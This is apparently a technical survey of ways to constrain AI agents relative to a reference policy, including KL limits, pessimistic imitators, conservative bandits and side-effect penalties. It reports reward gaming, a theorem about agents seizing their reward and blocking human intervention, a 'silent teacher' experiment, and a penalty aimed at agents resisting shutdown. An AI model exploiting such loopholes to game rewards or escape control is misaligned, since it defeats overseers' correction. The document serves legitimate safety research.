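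The researchers used this by multiplying the KL penalty at each token by a power of the reference's certainty, which ranges from 0 to 1. With a power of 10, the penalty keeps 90% of its strength at a certainty of 0.99 and less than 1% at a certainty of 0.6. In a test with N = 7, the model learned eight-digit addition much better than with the standard penalty, which often pulled the decisive tokens back towards their original probabilities. But the penalty stays close to full strength where the reference is confidently wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not address over-confidence.

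*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method meant to recover correct tokens to which the reference gives little probability. The method varies the KL penalty with an estimate of the model's epistemic uncertainty. This estimate is closer to the information needed to set a limit, but the method depends on its quality.

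Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly made reasoning models more likely to give correct answers they could already find. They compared models before and after training, drawing up to 16,384 answers per question. Across 3,404 questions, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 after training that it had not solved before, but no longer solved 175 that it had. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the same training method raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the original model also solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

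A KL penalty alone would not produce these losses. If rewards are simply right or wrong, the ideal solution under this penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1, so no correct answer should become harder to find. The study compared complete training recipes, so it can't show whether the reference, the lack of useful samples or something else caused the losses.

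The same study gives a reason not to blame supervised fine-tuning in general. When both methods started from the same model and dataset, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning gained solutions to 49 olympiad problems and lost 25, while the one trained with reinforcement learning gained 25 and lost 61. Good examples can supply answers a model would almost never find by sampling.

### Combining a relative and an absolute limit

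Another remedy is to mix a small uniform share into the reference, so that no action has a probability near zero. If the share is m and there are n possible actions, the mixed reference gives action a the probability

(1 − m) · q(a) + m/n

A ratio cap of c on this mixture then means

p(a) ≤ c(1 − m) · q(a) + c · m/n

The first term is a relative limit, and the second is an absolute allowance that is the same for every action. With c = 2, m = 0.01 and four possible actions, the allowance is 0.005, so even an action that the original reference never takes can have a probability of up to 0.005.

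Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics without exposing any one person's data, has a similar form. In its (ε, δ) version, the probability of any result may change by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ, when one person's data change. The corresponding limit on a policy is

p(E) ≤ k · q(E) + δ for every event E

The cap on the mixed reference guarantees this with k = c(1 − m) and δ = cm, because the allowances of all actions add up to cm. The reverse is not true, because the privacy form lets a single action use all of δ, while the uniform mixture gives each action only an equal share. Differential privacy also applies in both directions, so it restricts decreases as well as increases.

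The event that comes closest to breaking the limit contains exactly the actions for which p(a) exceeds k · q(a). The condition is therefore equivalent to

Σ max(0, p(a) − k · q(a)) ≤ δ

This is a ratio cap of k when δ = 0 and a total variation limit of δ when k = 1. A developer can set any combination of relative and absolute limits by choosing k and δ.

If costs are never negative and no action costs more than L, the combined limit guarantees

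expected cost under the new policy ≤ k · (expected cost under the reference) + δ · L

For the backup worth $50,000, with an expected cost of 5 cents under the reference and k = 2, a δ of 0.00001 keeps the expected cost at or below 60 cents. The probability of the command for the new archive format could then rise from almost zero to about one in 100,000. At that rate, the command may turn up in a long training run, where developers could notice that it works and add it to the demonstrations, but it would still be far too rare for the agent to use reliably.

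The uniform mixture also limits the KL divergence to at most log(n/m), because every action now has a reference probability of at least m/n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and m = 0.01, the limit is 16.1 nats per token. This prevents arbitrarily large values, but an action that was almost impossible under the original reference still incurs a heavy penalty.

A uniform share suits a short list of sensible actions better than a vocabulary in which most tokens make no sense at any given point. A mixed reference with m = 0.01 for each token would put about ten random tokens into a 1,000-token answer. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a reasoning model for keeping its entropy high encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost" along with useful ones such as "wait", and performance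 collapsed sooner than without the reward. Their alternative discards the least likely tokens and protects the moderately rare ones that remain. It averaged 60.17% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods.

Flattening the whole reference has a similar weakness. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) generalises the KL-penalised objective so that the solution uses q(a)^α in place of q(a), where α below 1 makes the reference less certain. An entropy bonus does the same. If the objective is

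average reward − β · KL(p, q) + τ · entropy of p

the solution is proportional to q(a)^(β/(β + τ)) · exp(r(a)/(β + τ)). *Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives an objective with such a term from a statistical model of preferences. With α = 0.5, a probability of 10⁻¹² becomes about 10⁻⁶. But if 100,000 different tokens each have a probability of 10⁻¹², their combined share rises from one in ten million to about 9%. An action with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

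Jensen–Shannon divergence softens the reference by comparing each policy with an equal mixture of both and averaging the two KL divergences, so it can never exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats. Raising a token's probability from 10⁻¹² to 0.5 takes only 0.22 nats, compared with 13.1 under KL. For small increases from almost zero, the divergence is about 0.35 times the new probability, so a limit on it works almost like an absolute limit and protects equally little against the deletion.

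*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) approximates Jensen–Shannon divergence with the variance of the probability ratio, and states that this variance also stays well-behaved when the reference's probability approaches zero. But the variance is the chi-squared divergence, which is 2.5 × 10¹¹ for the same token. The approximation holds only while ratios stay close to one. An estimate from samples of the old policy can still be small, because those samples would almost never include the token.

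Resetting the reference to the latest policy can also let a frozen action become likely, as it did with the overrated deletion in the earlier example. With β = 1 and a reward advantage of 1, about 28 rounds raise an action's probability from 10⁻¹² to more than one half. However, the guarantees that Huang and colleagues prove for resets depend on how many samples the original model needs, on average, to produce an optimal response, which is a trillion if that response has a probability of 10⁻¹².

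A better candidate for the mixture is a second policy trained on more kinds of situations. If m is 0.01 and this policy gives the restoration command a probability of 0.1 and the deletion a probability of 10⁻⁹, a ratio cap of 2 lets the command's probability rise to 0.002 but the deletion's to only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The two limits differ because the second policy reflects evidence about archives that the first one lacked.

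## When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

A relative limit can rule out only what the reference rules out, so it fails if the reference rules out too little. This is a practical problem because the reference can seldom be the policy developers trust. They may trust a group of careful people, but have only a model trained to predict what those people would do.

Let h stand for the people's probabilities, q for the imitator's and p for the new policy's. Suppose the people never delete the backup, the imitator gives the deletion a probability of 0.01, and the new policy copies the imitator exactly. Then

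KL(h, q) = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01

KL(p, q) = 0

KL(p, h) = infinite

Cohen and colleagues use this two-outcome construction to prove that the first two divergences can both be below any positive limit while the third is infinite. KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two towns each within 10 kilometres of a third are at most 20 kilometres apart.

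Better imitation does not remove the problem, because training an imitator reduces KL(h, q), which averages the log-ratio of h to q over people's actions. For rare actions, KL in this direction works almost like an absolute limit, so a well-trained imitator can still give a little probability to things people never do. A KL limit measured from the imitator then allows the AI to do these things.

### How a simple policy hides inside the imitator

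The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, a weighted average of many hypotheses about how people choose actions. After each human action, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

If one hypothesis has a weight of 0.001, the imitator gives every future sequence of actions at least 0.001 times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A policy that follows this hypothesis exactly therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, however many actions it takes. Switching to the hypothesis adds some KL divergence at first, but the imitator eventually predicts the same behaviour, and further actions add almost nothing.

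The hypotheses in the theorem are all the computer programs that can make such predictions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves it. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, known as Solomonoff induction. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take an event E that has never happened and is easy to describe, such as the agent being about to email the White House.
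2. For each program, write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens. From then on, the variant searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible proxy reward and predicts that people will follow it.
3. The variant is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Before E, both programs make identical predictions, so no data about people's behaviour can change the ratio of their weights.
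5. When E first happens, the variants together still have at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking policy.

That policy's divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is therefore bounded by

KL(p, q) < Δ · log 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · q(history)) + d

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, and U is the proxy's scoring rule. The policy's expected score exceeds v, which can be any number below the maximum. The search uses v, multiplied by the probability of the history so far, to know when to stop, and v can be chosen to make that product simple. The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports.)

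A policy that scores almost as high as possible has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most the length of the policy's description, even if the people the imitator imitates would never behave that way. The policy can also copy the imitator until E happens, which adds no KL divergence, and then use the whole KL budget.

The theorem describes what a KL limit permits. Whether that is harmful depends on a further premise, that a nearly maximal proxy reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could score highest by taking control of its own reward and preventing people from intervening. The premise is plausible for a very capable agent with a flawed proxy, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

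The size of Δ matters just as much, and the theorem doesn't specify it. A limit of 10 nats is about 14 bits, less than two typed characters, and no ordinary programming language can express a planner that briefly. The bound therefore doesn't show that a lifetime limit this tight would fail. It is more worrying for limits on the average per token. At 0.01 nats per token, a million tokens allow 10,000 nats, enough for a program of about 1.8 kilobytes.

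### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, which raises K(E). Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your past month with the simplest one of your second month of life. They also note that self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

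They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of time and the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses the event "step T arrives", which is always new when it happens. Some huge numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple T ahead.

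The proposition is less alarming than it sounds, because such a step may come long after the agent has stopped running. But a weaker version holds within a realistic lifetime. About 30 bits are enough to write any step number up to a billion, and about 40 are enough for any up to a trillion. A thousandfold increase in experience therefore raises the complexity of this kind of event by only about 10 bits, or 7 nats.

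### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had only been trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's reference policy. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

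The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a KL budget for the whole conversation into the policy. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's distribution with Mixtral's to match that amount. The budget rose gradually from zero during the first half of training. Three runs ended with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned much less than the others.

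With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher could not change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost all of its budget trying to cause silence, with moderate success.

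GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the first teacher in each pair. The margins of error range from 2.2 to 5.1 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

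The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens and trained the agents further with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, but the teacher did not behave more normally. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. This is good evidence for setting a budget for the whole conversation instead of an average per token.

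It is less certain that the teacher also moved more than 10 nats from real human conversation. A policy that stays within 10 nats of its reference can make an event certain only if the event's probability under the reference is at least one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Their guess is reasonable, but nobody measured how often this happens, and Mixtral's training text may have included blank templates and broken transcripts with the same pattern.

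The experiment also does not test the theorem's requirement that reward-seeking itself have a short description. Silence is simple and probably earns the highest reward, but its simplicity does not come from earning that reward. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian imitator, although its training objective is the one a Bayesian would choose. The experiment does show that an optimiser can find a simple pattern to which the reference assigns too much probability, and then continue it with little further increase in KL divergence.

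In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through tiny changes. The reader suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens. Summarizing never increases KL divergence, so a limit on summaries would constrain the AI further only if it were stricter than the limit on tokens.

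No one appears to have repeated the experiment on a stronger model. The closest later result suggests the opposite, but it tests something different. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that models trained without its KL penalty exploited flaws in their reward 41.8% to 54.7% of the time. Even a penalty weight of 0.01 cut this to 0.7% or less, except under one prompt, labelled "Pro-hack", where the rate was 7.6%. A weak penalty can therefore largely prevent an exploit that the reference seldom uses. The result doesn't show what happens when the reference gives the exploit too high a probability, or when an agent has a fixed budget and enough training to find the best way to use it.

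Training practice has also changed. The version that Cohen and colleagues published in July 2025 describes all leading language models as KL-regularised to a purely predictive model. But some developers have dropped the KL term, and others use a different reference. *ARMOR*, for example, measures KL from the best checkpoint of an earlier reinforcement learning run, because performance deteriorated quickly when the original model was the reference. The theorem does not directly cover such a checkpoint, since it no longer imitates people, but there is no new reason to trust the checkpoint in unprecedented situations.

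### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a reference that underestimates every action's probability, an idea from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator in that paper keeps a hypothesis only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses at least as likely. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the leftover probability, the imitator asks a person to choose.

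Suppose three hypotheses about an unfamiliar disk have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and α is 0.05, so all three count.

| Action | Weight 0.7 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.1 | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Remove duplicates | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| Delete the only backup | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ask a person | – | – | – | – | 0.4 |

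A policy can make the deletion certain by deviating from the Bayesian average by log 25, or about 3.2 nats, but it can't do so under any finite limit on deviation from the pessimistic imitator.

The guarantee is easy to prove. If the true description of the people is among the hypotheses that count, the imitator's probability for each action is never above theirs, so q(a) ≤ h(a). Lowering the denominator raises log(p(a)/q(a)), and therefore

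KL(p, q) ≥ KL(p, h)

Any policy within the budget measured from the imitator is also within the budget measured from the people it imitates. The same is true of a ratio cap, because p(a) ≤ c · q(a) implies p(a) ≤ c · h(a), where p, q and h are the probabilities that the policy, the imitator and the people take action a.

The probability that the true description always stays among the hypotheses that count is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the bound is 99.9%. But nobody knows w in advance, so α is hard to choose. The guarantee also no longer holds if no hypothesis describes the people exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call these the main weaknesses of their results.

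The other cost is the people's time. If θ is the probability of asking at each step and n is the number of possible actions, then over an infinite lifetime

expected sum of θ³ ≤ n · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, requests must become rarer over time. But with three actions and the values above, the bound is about 7 × 10³⁴, which would allow asking at every step for longer than any agent will run. The researchers call the dependence on w disappointing and suggest that starting with a period of pure observation would often help, since it can quickly raise the weight of the true description.

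Results were much better in a small simulation. An imitator learned to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, with about half a million hypotheses and α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the steps when a client needed a restaurant, and no client quit. However, the hypotheses included the true description by design, and the clients' tastes never changed.

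In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can cause irreparable harm and learns only by asking a mentor. They prove that, in general, an agent whose requests become rare is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. Both the request rate and the added risk can fall to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn and actions that are safe in one situation are usually safe in similar ones. Their algorithm doesn't need a Bayesian average over all programs, but it is designed only to match the mentor, not to supply a reference for an agent meant to outperform the mentor.

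No one knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues mention replacing the hypotheses with several trained models, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method of Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, is similar and practical. It also relies on the lowest probabilities among several models, and it declines to answer when they disagree. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources produced pictures with a hidden credit card number. The method never returned such a picture, and the share of prompts it declined fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. The overlap between separately trained language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer.

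The remedy also limits what the agent can achieve. Another reader in the forum discussion objected that it works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. For example, you might reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it were ones you would not plausibly take. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and aim for performance that is "decently superhuman" and not catastrophic. An agent can exceed the people it imitates by consistently choosing the best of what they sometimes do, but it can't take a step that no person would take.

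### The same reference under an absolute limit

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality. If the imitator is within 0.01 of the people it imitates and the policy is within 0.01 of the imitator, the policy is within 0.02 of those people. An error in the reference therefore adds at most its own size to the permitted deviation.

In the two-outcome example, the people never delete the backup, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 0.01. An absolute limit of 0.01 therefore lets the probability rise to 0.02, instead of the 0.01 it would allow with the people themselves as the reference. Under a KL limit of 0.1 nats, the imitator's error raises the maximum probability from 0 to 0.08. With a KL limit of about 4.6 nats, the AI could be certain to delete the backup.

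The contrast is larger for the theorem's reward-seeking policy. Suppose Δ is 30 bits, so the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about one in a billion. A KL budget of 21 nats lets the agent adopt that behaviour with certainty. Applied to the agent's whole lifetime, a total variation limit of 0.01 keeps the probability to about 0.01, and a ratio cap of 2 keeps it to about two in a billion. KL's weakness therefore comes from its logarithm, not from measuring deviation by ratios, since a ratio cap can only multiply the imitator's error by a fixed factor.

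An absolute limit is still not a good substitute for a better reference. Even with a perfect reference, the best policy under an absolute limit adds probability only to actions that are optimal for the proxy. The triangle inequality also gives only a weak guarantee when the imitator is inaccurate. In an unprecedented situation, the imitator might be 0.3 away from what the people would do, and an absolute limit of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the policy is within 0.31 of what they would do.

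## Limits set as a share of the reference's results

Instead of limiting what a policy does, a developer can limit how much worse its results may be than the reference's. Let V be the new policy's average reward and V₀ the reference's, which this literature calls the baseline. A proportional rule requires

V ≥ (1 − α) · V₀

and a fixed-loss rule requires

V ≥ V₀ − κ

where α is a share and κ is an amount of reward. With α = 0.1, the new policy must earn at least nine tenths of what the reference earns.

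Both rules protect only what the reward measures. In the quantilizer example, the reference freed 14 GB per task on average, so the proportional rule requires 12.6 GB. A policy that deletes the only backup every time frees 500 GB and so satisfies the rule. Performance rules suit a different problem, in which the reward is right but the AI must try unfamiliar actions to learn, and some of them will turn out badly.

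### Saving up allowance before exploring

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in a multi-armed bandit, a model of repeated choice. In each round, the learner picks one option, called an arm, and receives a noisy reward. One arm is a default with a known average reward μ₀, and the K others are untried. The paper's example is a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

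The rule requires that, after every round t, the average rewards of the arms chosen so far add up to at least (1 − α) · μ₀ · t. Each default round therefore adds αμ₀ to an allowance that the learner can use later. If μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a default round adds 0.05. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a trial of an unknown arm uses up at most 0.45, and nine default rounds add enough to the allowance for one trial.

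The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each arm's average reward.
2. Pick the arm with the highest upper limit as the candidate.
3. Add up the lower limits of all arms played so far and of the candidate, and subtract (1 − α) · μ₀ · t.
4. If the result is at least zero, play the candidate. Otherwise play the default.

Regret is the reward lost compared with playing the best arm in every round. With high probability, the algorithm obeys the rule throughout, and its regret after n rounds is at most of the order of

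√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the usual regret without the rule, and the second is the price of the rule. For α = 0.1, that price is 20KL with a baseline of 0.5 and 1,000KL with a baseline of 0.01.

Noise explains this growth, which is surprising at first because nine default rounds provide enough allowance for one trial at either baseline. The algorithm values each arm at the bottom of its confidence interval, and this pessimism uses up an amount of allowance that depends on the noise and on the gaps between arms. If the noise and gaps stay the same while the baseline shrinks, each default round adds less allowance, so the learner needs more of them.

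A simpler algorithm that saves all its allowance first and then explores freely does much worse, because the factor 1/(αμ₀) then multiplies the main regret term instead of being added to it. Wu and colleagues also prove that, unless μ₀ is very close to 0 or 1, every algorithm that obeys the rule must lose on the order of K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, so this loss comes from the rule and not from a weakness in their method. It matters less in long runs, because the loss the rule permits grows in proportion to n, while ordinary regret grows only with the square root of n. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) proves that the rule's effect on regret also shrinks as managers check the rule less often, and eventually disappears.

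Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the method to problems such as choosing advertisements, where features link the options and a trial of one reveals something about the others. Their proof gives a price proportional to

Δₕ / (αr · (αr + Δₗ))

where r is the least the baseline earns in any round, and Δₕ and Δₗ are the largest and smallest gaps between the best action and the baseline's. (The published theorem counts the second factor of the denominator twice, once inside a constant.) If the baseline is sometimes optimal, Δₗ is zero, and reducing r from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the price 2,500 times higher. In simulations with 100 actions, the algorithm always obeyed the rule, while the unrestricted version broke it in many of the first 1,000 rounds.

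### When actions have lasting effects

In a bandit, an agent can always rebuild its allowance by returning to the default. This isn't guaranteed when the agent's actions change its situation. If it deletes a backup, for example, even the reference policy will then do worse than it would have with the backup intact.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare the expected total reward of all the policies played so far with what the reference would have earned since the start. For tasks that never end, their bound on the time spent following the reference grows with the square root of the total time, rather than logarithmically as in a bandit. The bound also rises as the product of α and the reference's reward gets smaller. They tested the algorithm on a stock-keeping problem in which the reference earned 0.565 per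 step and the best policy 0.603. Their algorithm never broke the rule, but the unrestricted algorithm often did, especially when α was small.

A rule on the running total lets an agent perform very badly for a while if it has saved enough allowance beforehand. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the proportional rule to every round. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, allow a fixed loss in each episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task. The agent can't save allowance between episodes, so their algorithm mixes the reference with a more exploratory policy. Suppose an episode consists of one decision, the reference earns 0.5, the allowed loss κ is 0.05 and the exploratory policy might earn nothing. The agent can then follow the exploratory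 policy 10% of the time, for an expected reward of at least 0.45.

The loss this rule adds is proportional to Δ₀/κ², where Δ₀ is the gap between the reference and the best policy. The reference's own reward level does not appear in this expression. The rule constrains only the expected reward of each policy, so in the example above one episode in ten could still earn nothing. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the rule's protection when they argue that a per-episode rule can keep a robot from being damaged while it learns to walk.

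Another fixed-loss approach limits the total loss over the whole run. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) lets the expected total loss against the baseline grow only logarithmically, whereas a loss of κ per episode adds up in proportion to the number of episodes.

### Baselines near or below zero

The table compares a proportional rule with α = 0.1 and a fixed-loss rule with κ = 0.05.

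| Baseline reward | Minimum under the proportional rule | Loss it permits | Minimum under the fixed-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −10 | −9 | none: must gain 1 | −10.05 |

With a baseline of 0.01, the proportional rule permits almost no loss, much as a ratio cap permits almost no change in the probability of an action that the reference almost never takes. With a baseline of zero, default rounds add nothing to the allowance, so the agent can never build up enough for a risky trial. With a baseline of −10, every default round reduces the allowance by 1 and copying the reference breaks the rule, so no policy complies if the reference is already the best possible one.

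The theorems exclude these cases by assumption. Kazerouni and colleagues require the baseline to earn at least some positive amount in every round, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also assumes a positive default reward. But whether a reward is positive often depends only on how it was expressed.

Suppose a developer adds 20 to every reward. The baseline of −10 becomes 10, and the proportional rule now permits 9, which is −11 on the old scale. A policy that previously had to improve by 1 may now get worse by 1. In general, adding b to every reward changes the permitted loss from αV₀ to α(V₀ + b). The fixed-loss rule doesn't change, because b cancels from V₀ − V. Nor does the ranking of policies, provided that b is added once per episode or every episode has the same length. (A bonus at every step would favour policies that make episodes longer.)

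A business faces the same choice when it decides whether to measure revenue or profit. If revenue is $1,000,000 and fixed costs are $950,000, a 10% rule on revenue permits a drop of $100,000, which turns a $50,000 profit into a $50,000 loss. A 10% rule on profit permits a drop of only $5,000. Both measures have a meaningful zero, so the company has to decide which one matters to its survival.

Fixed-loss rules, unlike proportional ones, have the weakness of depending on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every reward by 100, a proportional rule still permits the same policies, but a fixed loss limit of 0.05 becomes a hundred times stricter. Proportional rules are therefore convenient when one standard has to cover many products or tasks with different reward scales, as long as a reward of zero means the same thing in all of them.

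Replacing αV₀ with α|V₀| repairs the negative case, so that a baseline of −10 permits −11, but it still permits no loss at zero. A better repair is to measure the loss as a share of a difference:

V ≥ V₀ − α · (V₀ − V₁)

where V₁ is the reward of some poor policy, such as doing nothing. Neither adding a constant nor multiplying by a positive number affects which policies this rule permits. It still becomes very strict when the reference is barely better than doing nothing, but then the strictness reflects a fact about the reference and not the choice of zero.

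### Rewards learned from comparisons

The choice of zero is a practical problem for language models. A reward model trained on people's rankings usually learns only differences between scores, so its zero is arbitrary. For example, Starling gives the chat model's texts an average score of −0.33. A 10% rule would then require a score of at least −0.297, which is higher than the chat model's own.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) applies the proportional rule to a quantity with a natural zero. An answer's score is the probability that a user would prefer it to the best available answer, so it lies between 0 and 0.5. If the reference's answers score 0.4 on average, α = 0.1 requires the AI's answers to average at least 0.36. Adding a constant to the underlying rewards does not change these probabilities.

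The algorithm shows a user two answers at a time, and the rule counts only the better one. When the allowance runs out, the algorithm can therefore keep learning by showing the reference's answer beside an informative alternative. The user may still see one terrible answer in each pair.

In simulations with α = 0.05, the cumulative score of an unrestricted algorithm fell to 83.9% of the reference's. The conservative version never fell below 99.1%, but its regret was 1.39 times the unrestricted algorithm's. Deb and colleagues tuned both algorithms beyond the settings their proofs cover, so the results are evidence about performance but don't test the guarantee. The proven bound on the added regret grows as 1/(α²s²), where s is a lower bound on the reference's score, so a reference that almost never beats the best answer is still a poor basis for a proportional rule.

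### Scaling in attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a similar division to discourage side effects. Its reference is a single action, doing nothing, and it measures deviation by how much an action changes what the agent could achieve afterwards.

The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could earn towards that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The method, AUP for short, defines

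penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

and trains the agent on

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 60 and 40 to the agent if it does nothing. Deleting the backup would change these values to 30 and 45. The penalty is 30 + 5 = 35 and the scale is 100, so with λ = 0.67, the default in the paper, the agent loses 0.23 of reward. Increases count as well as decreases because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and the designers want to discourage that.

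Dividing by the scale makes λ easier to interpret. Multiplying all auxiliary rewards by ten multiplies both the penalty and the scale by ten, so the agent behaves as before. In the paper's small grid worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could then achieve nothing further, so the penalty equalled the scale and the adjusted reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished the task, whichever random auxiliary rewards it had. A designer can therefore start with a high λ and reduce it until the agent does something useful.

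Even with the scale, adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards changes the deduction. If the task never ends and future rewards lose 0.4% of their value per step, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward raises each Q-value by 250. In the example, this raises the scale from 100 to 600 but leaves the penalty at 35, so the deduction falls from 0.23 to 0.04. Turner and colleagues also allow a different scale, the penalty of some mild action. They prove that added constants then cancel, but this scale is zero wherever the mild action changes nothing.

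The definition requires a positive scale, but a small positive scale can still make the deduction too large. Suppose an action changes the agent's total ability by 0.2. If doing nothing would leave a total of 100, the deduction at λ = 0.67 is about 0.001. If doing nothing would leave only 0.1, the deduction is 1.34, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal.

This can be desirable because an agent about to be switched off has little ability left if it does nothing, so resisting carries a very large penalty. But an agent on an almost full disk also has little ability left if it does nothing, so the useful action of freeing some space is penalized just as heavily. When the scale is large, even damaging actions carry only a small penalty. With administrator rights and a total of 10,000, the agent would lose only 0.002 for deleting the backup.

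A negative scale turns the penalty into a bonus for large changes, just as a negative baseline turns a permitted loss into a required gain. The 2023 review *Low impact agency* uses absolute values in the denominator, which prevents the bonus but not division by zero.

The experiments do not show that scaling helps. The full AUP design achieved the best outcome in all five grid worlds, but the variants it was compared with changed the baseline, the planning or the treatment of increases, and none removed the scale. A later version of AUP, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), used the average unscaled penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, and raised λ gradually to 0.1. In one of four tasks, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty. In another, it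 avoided only a quarter of the side effects. With λ above 0.5, it stopped moving.

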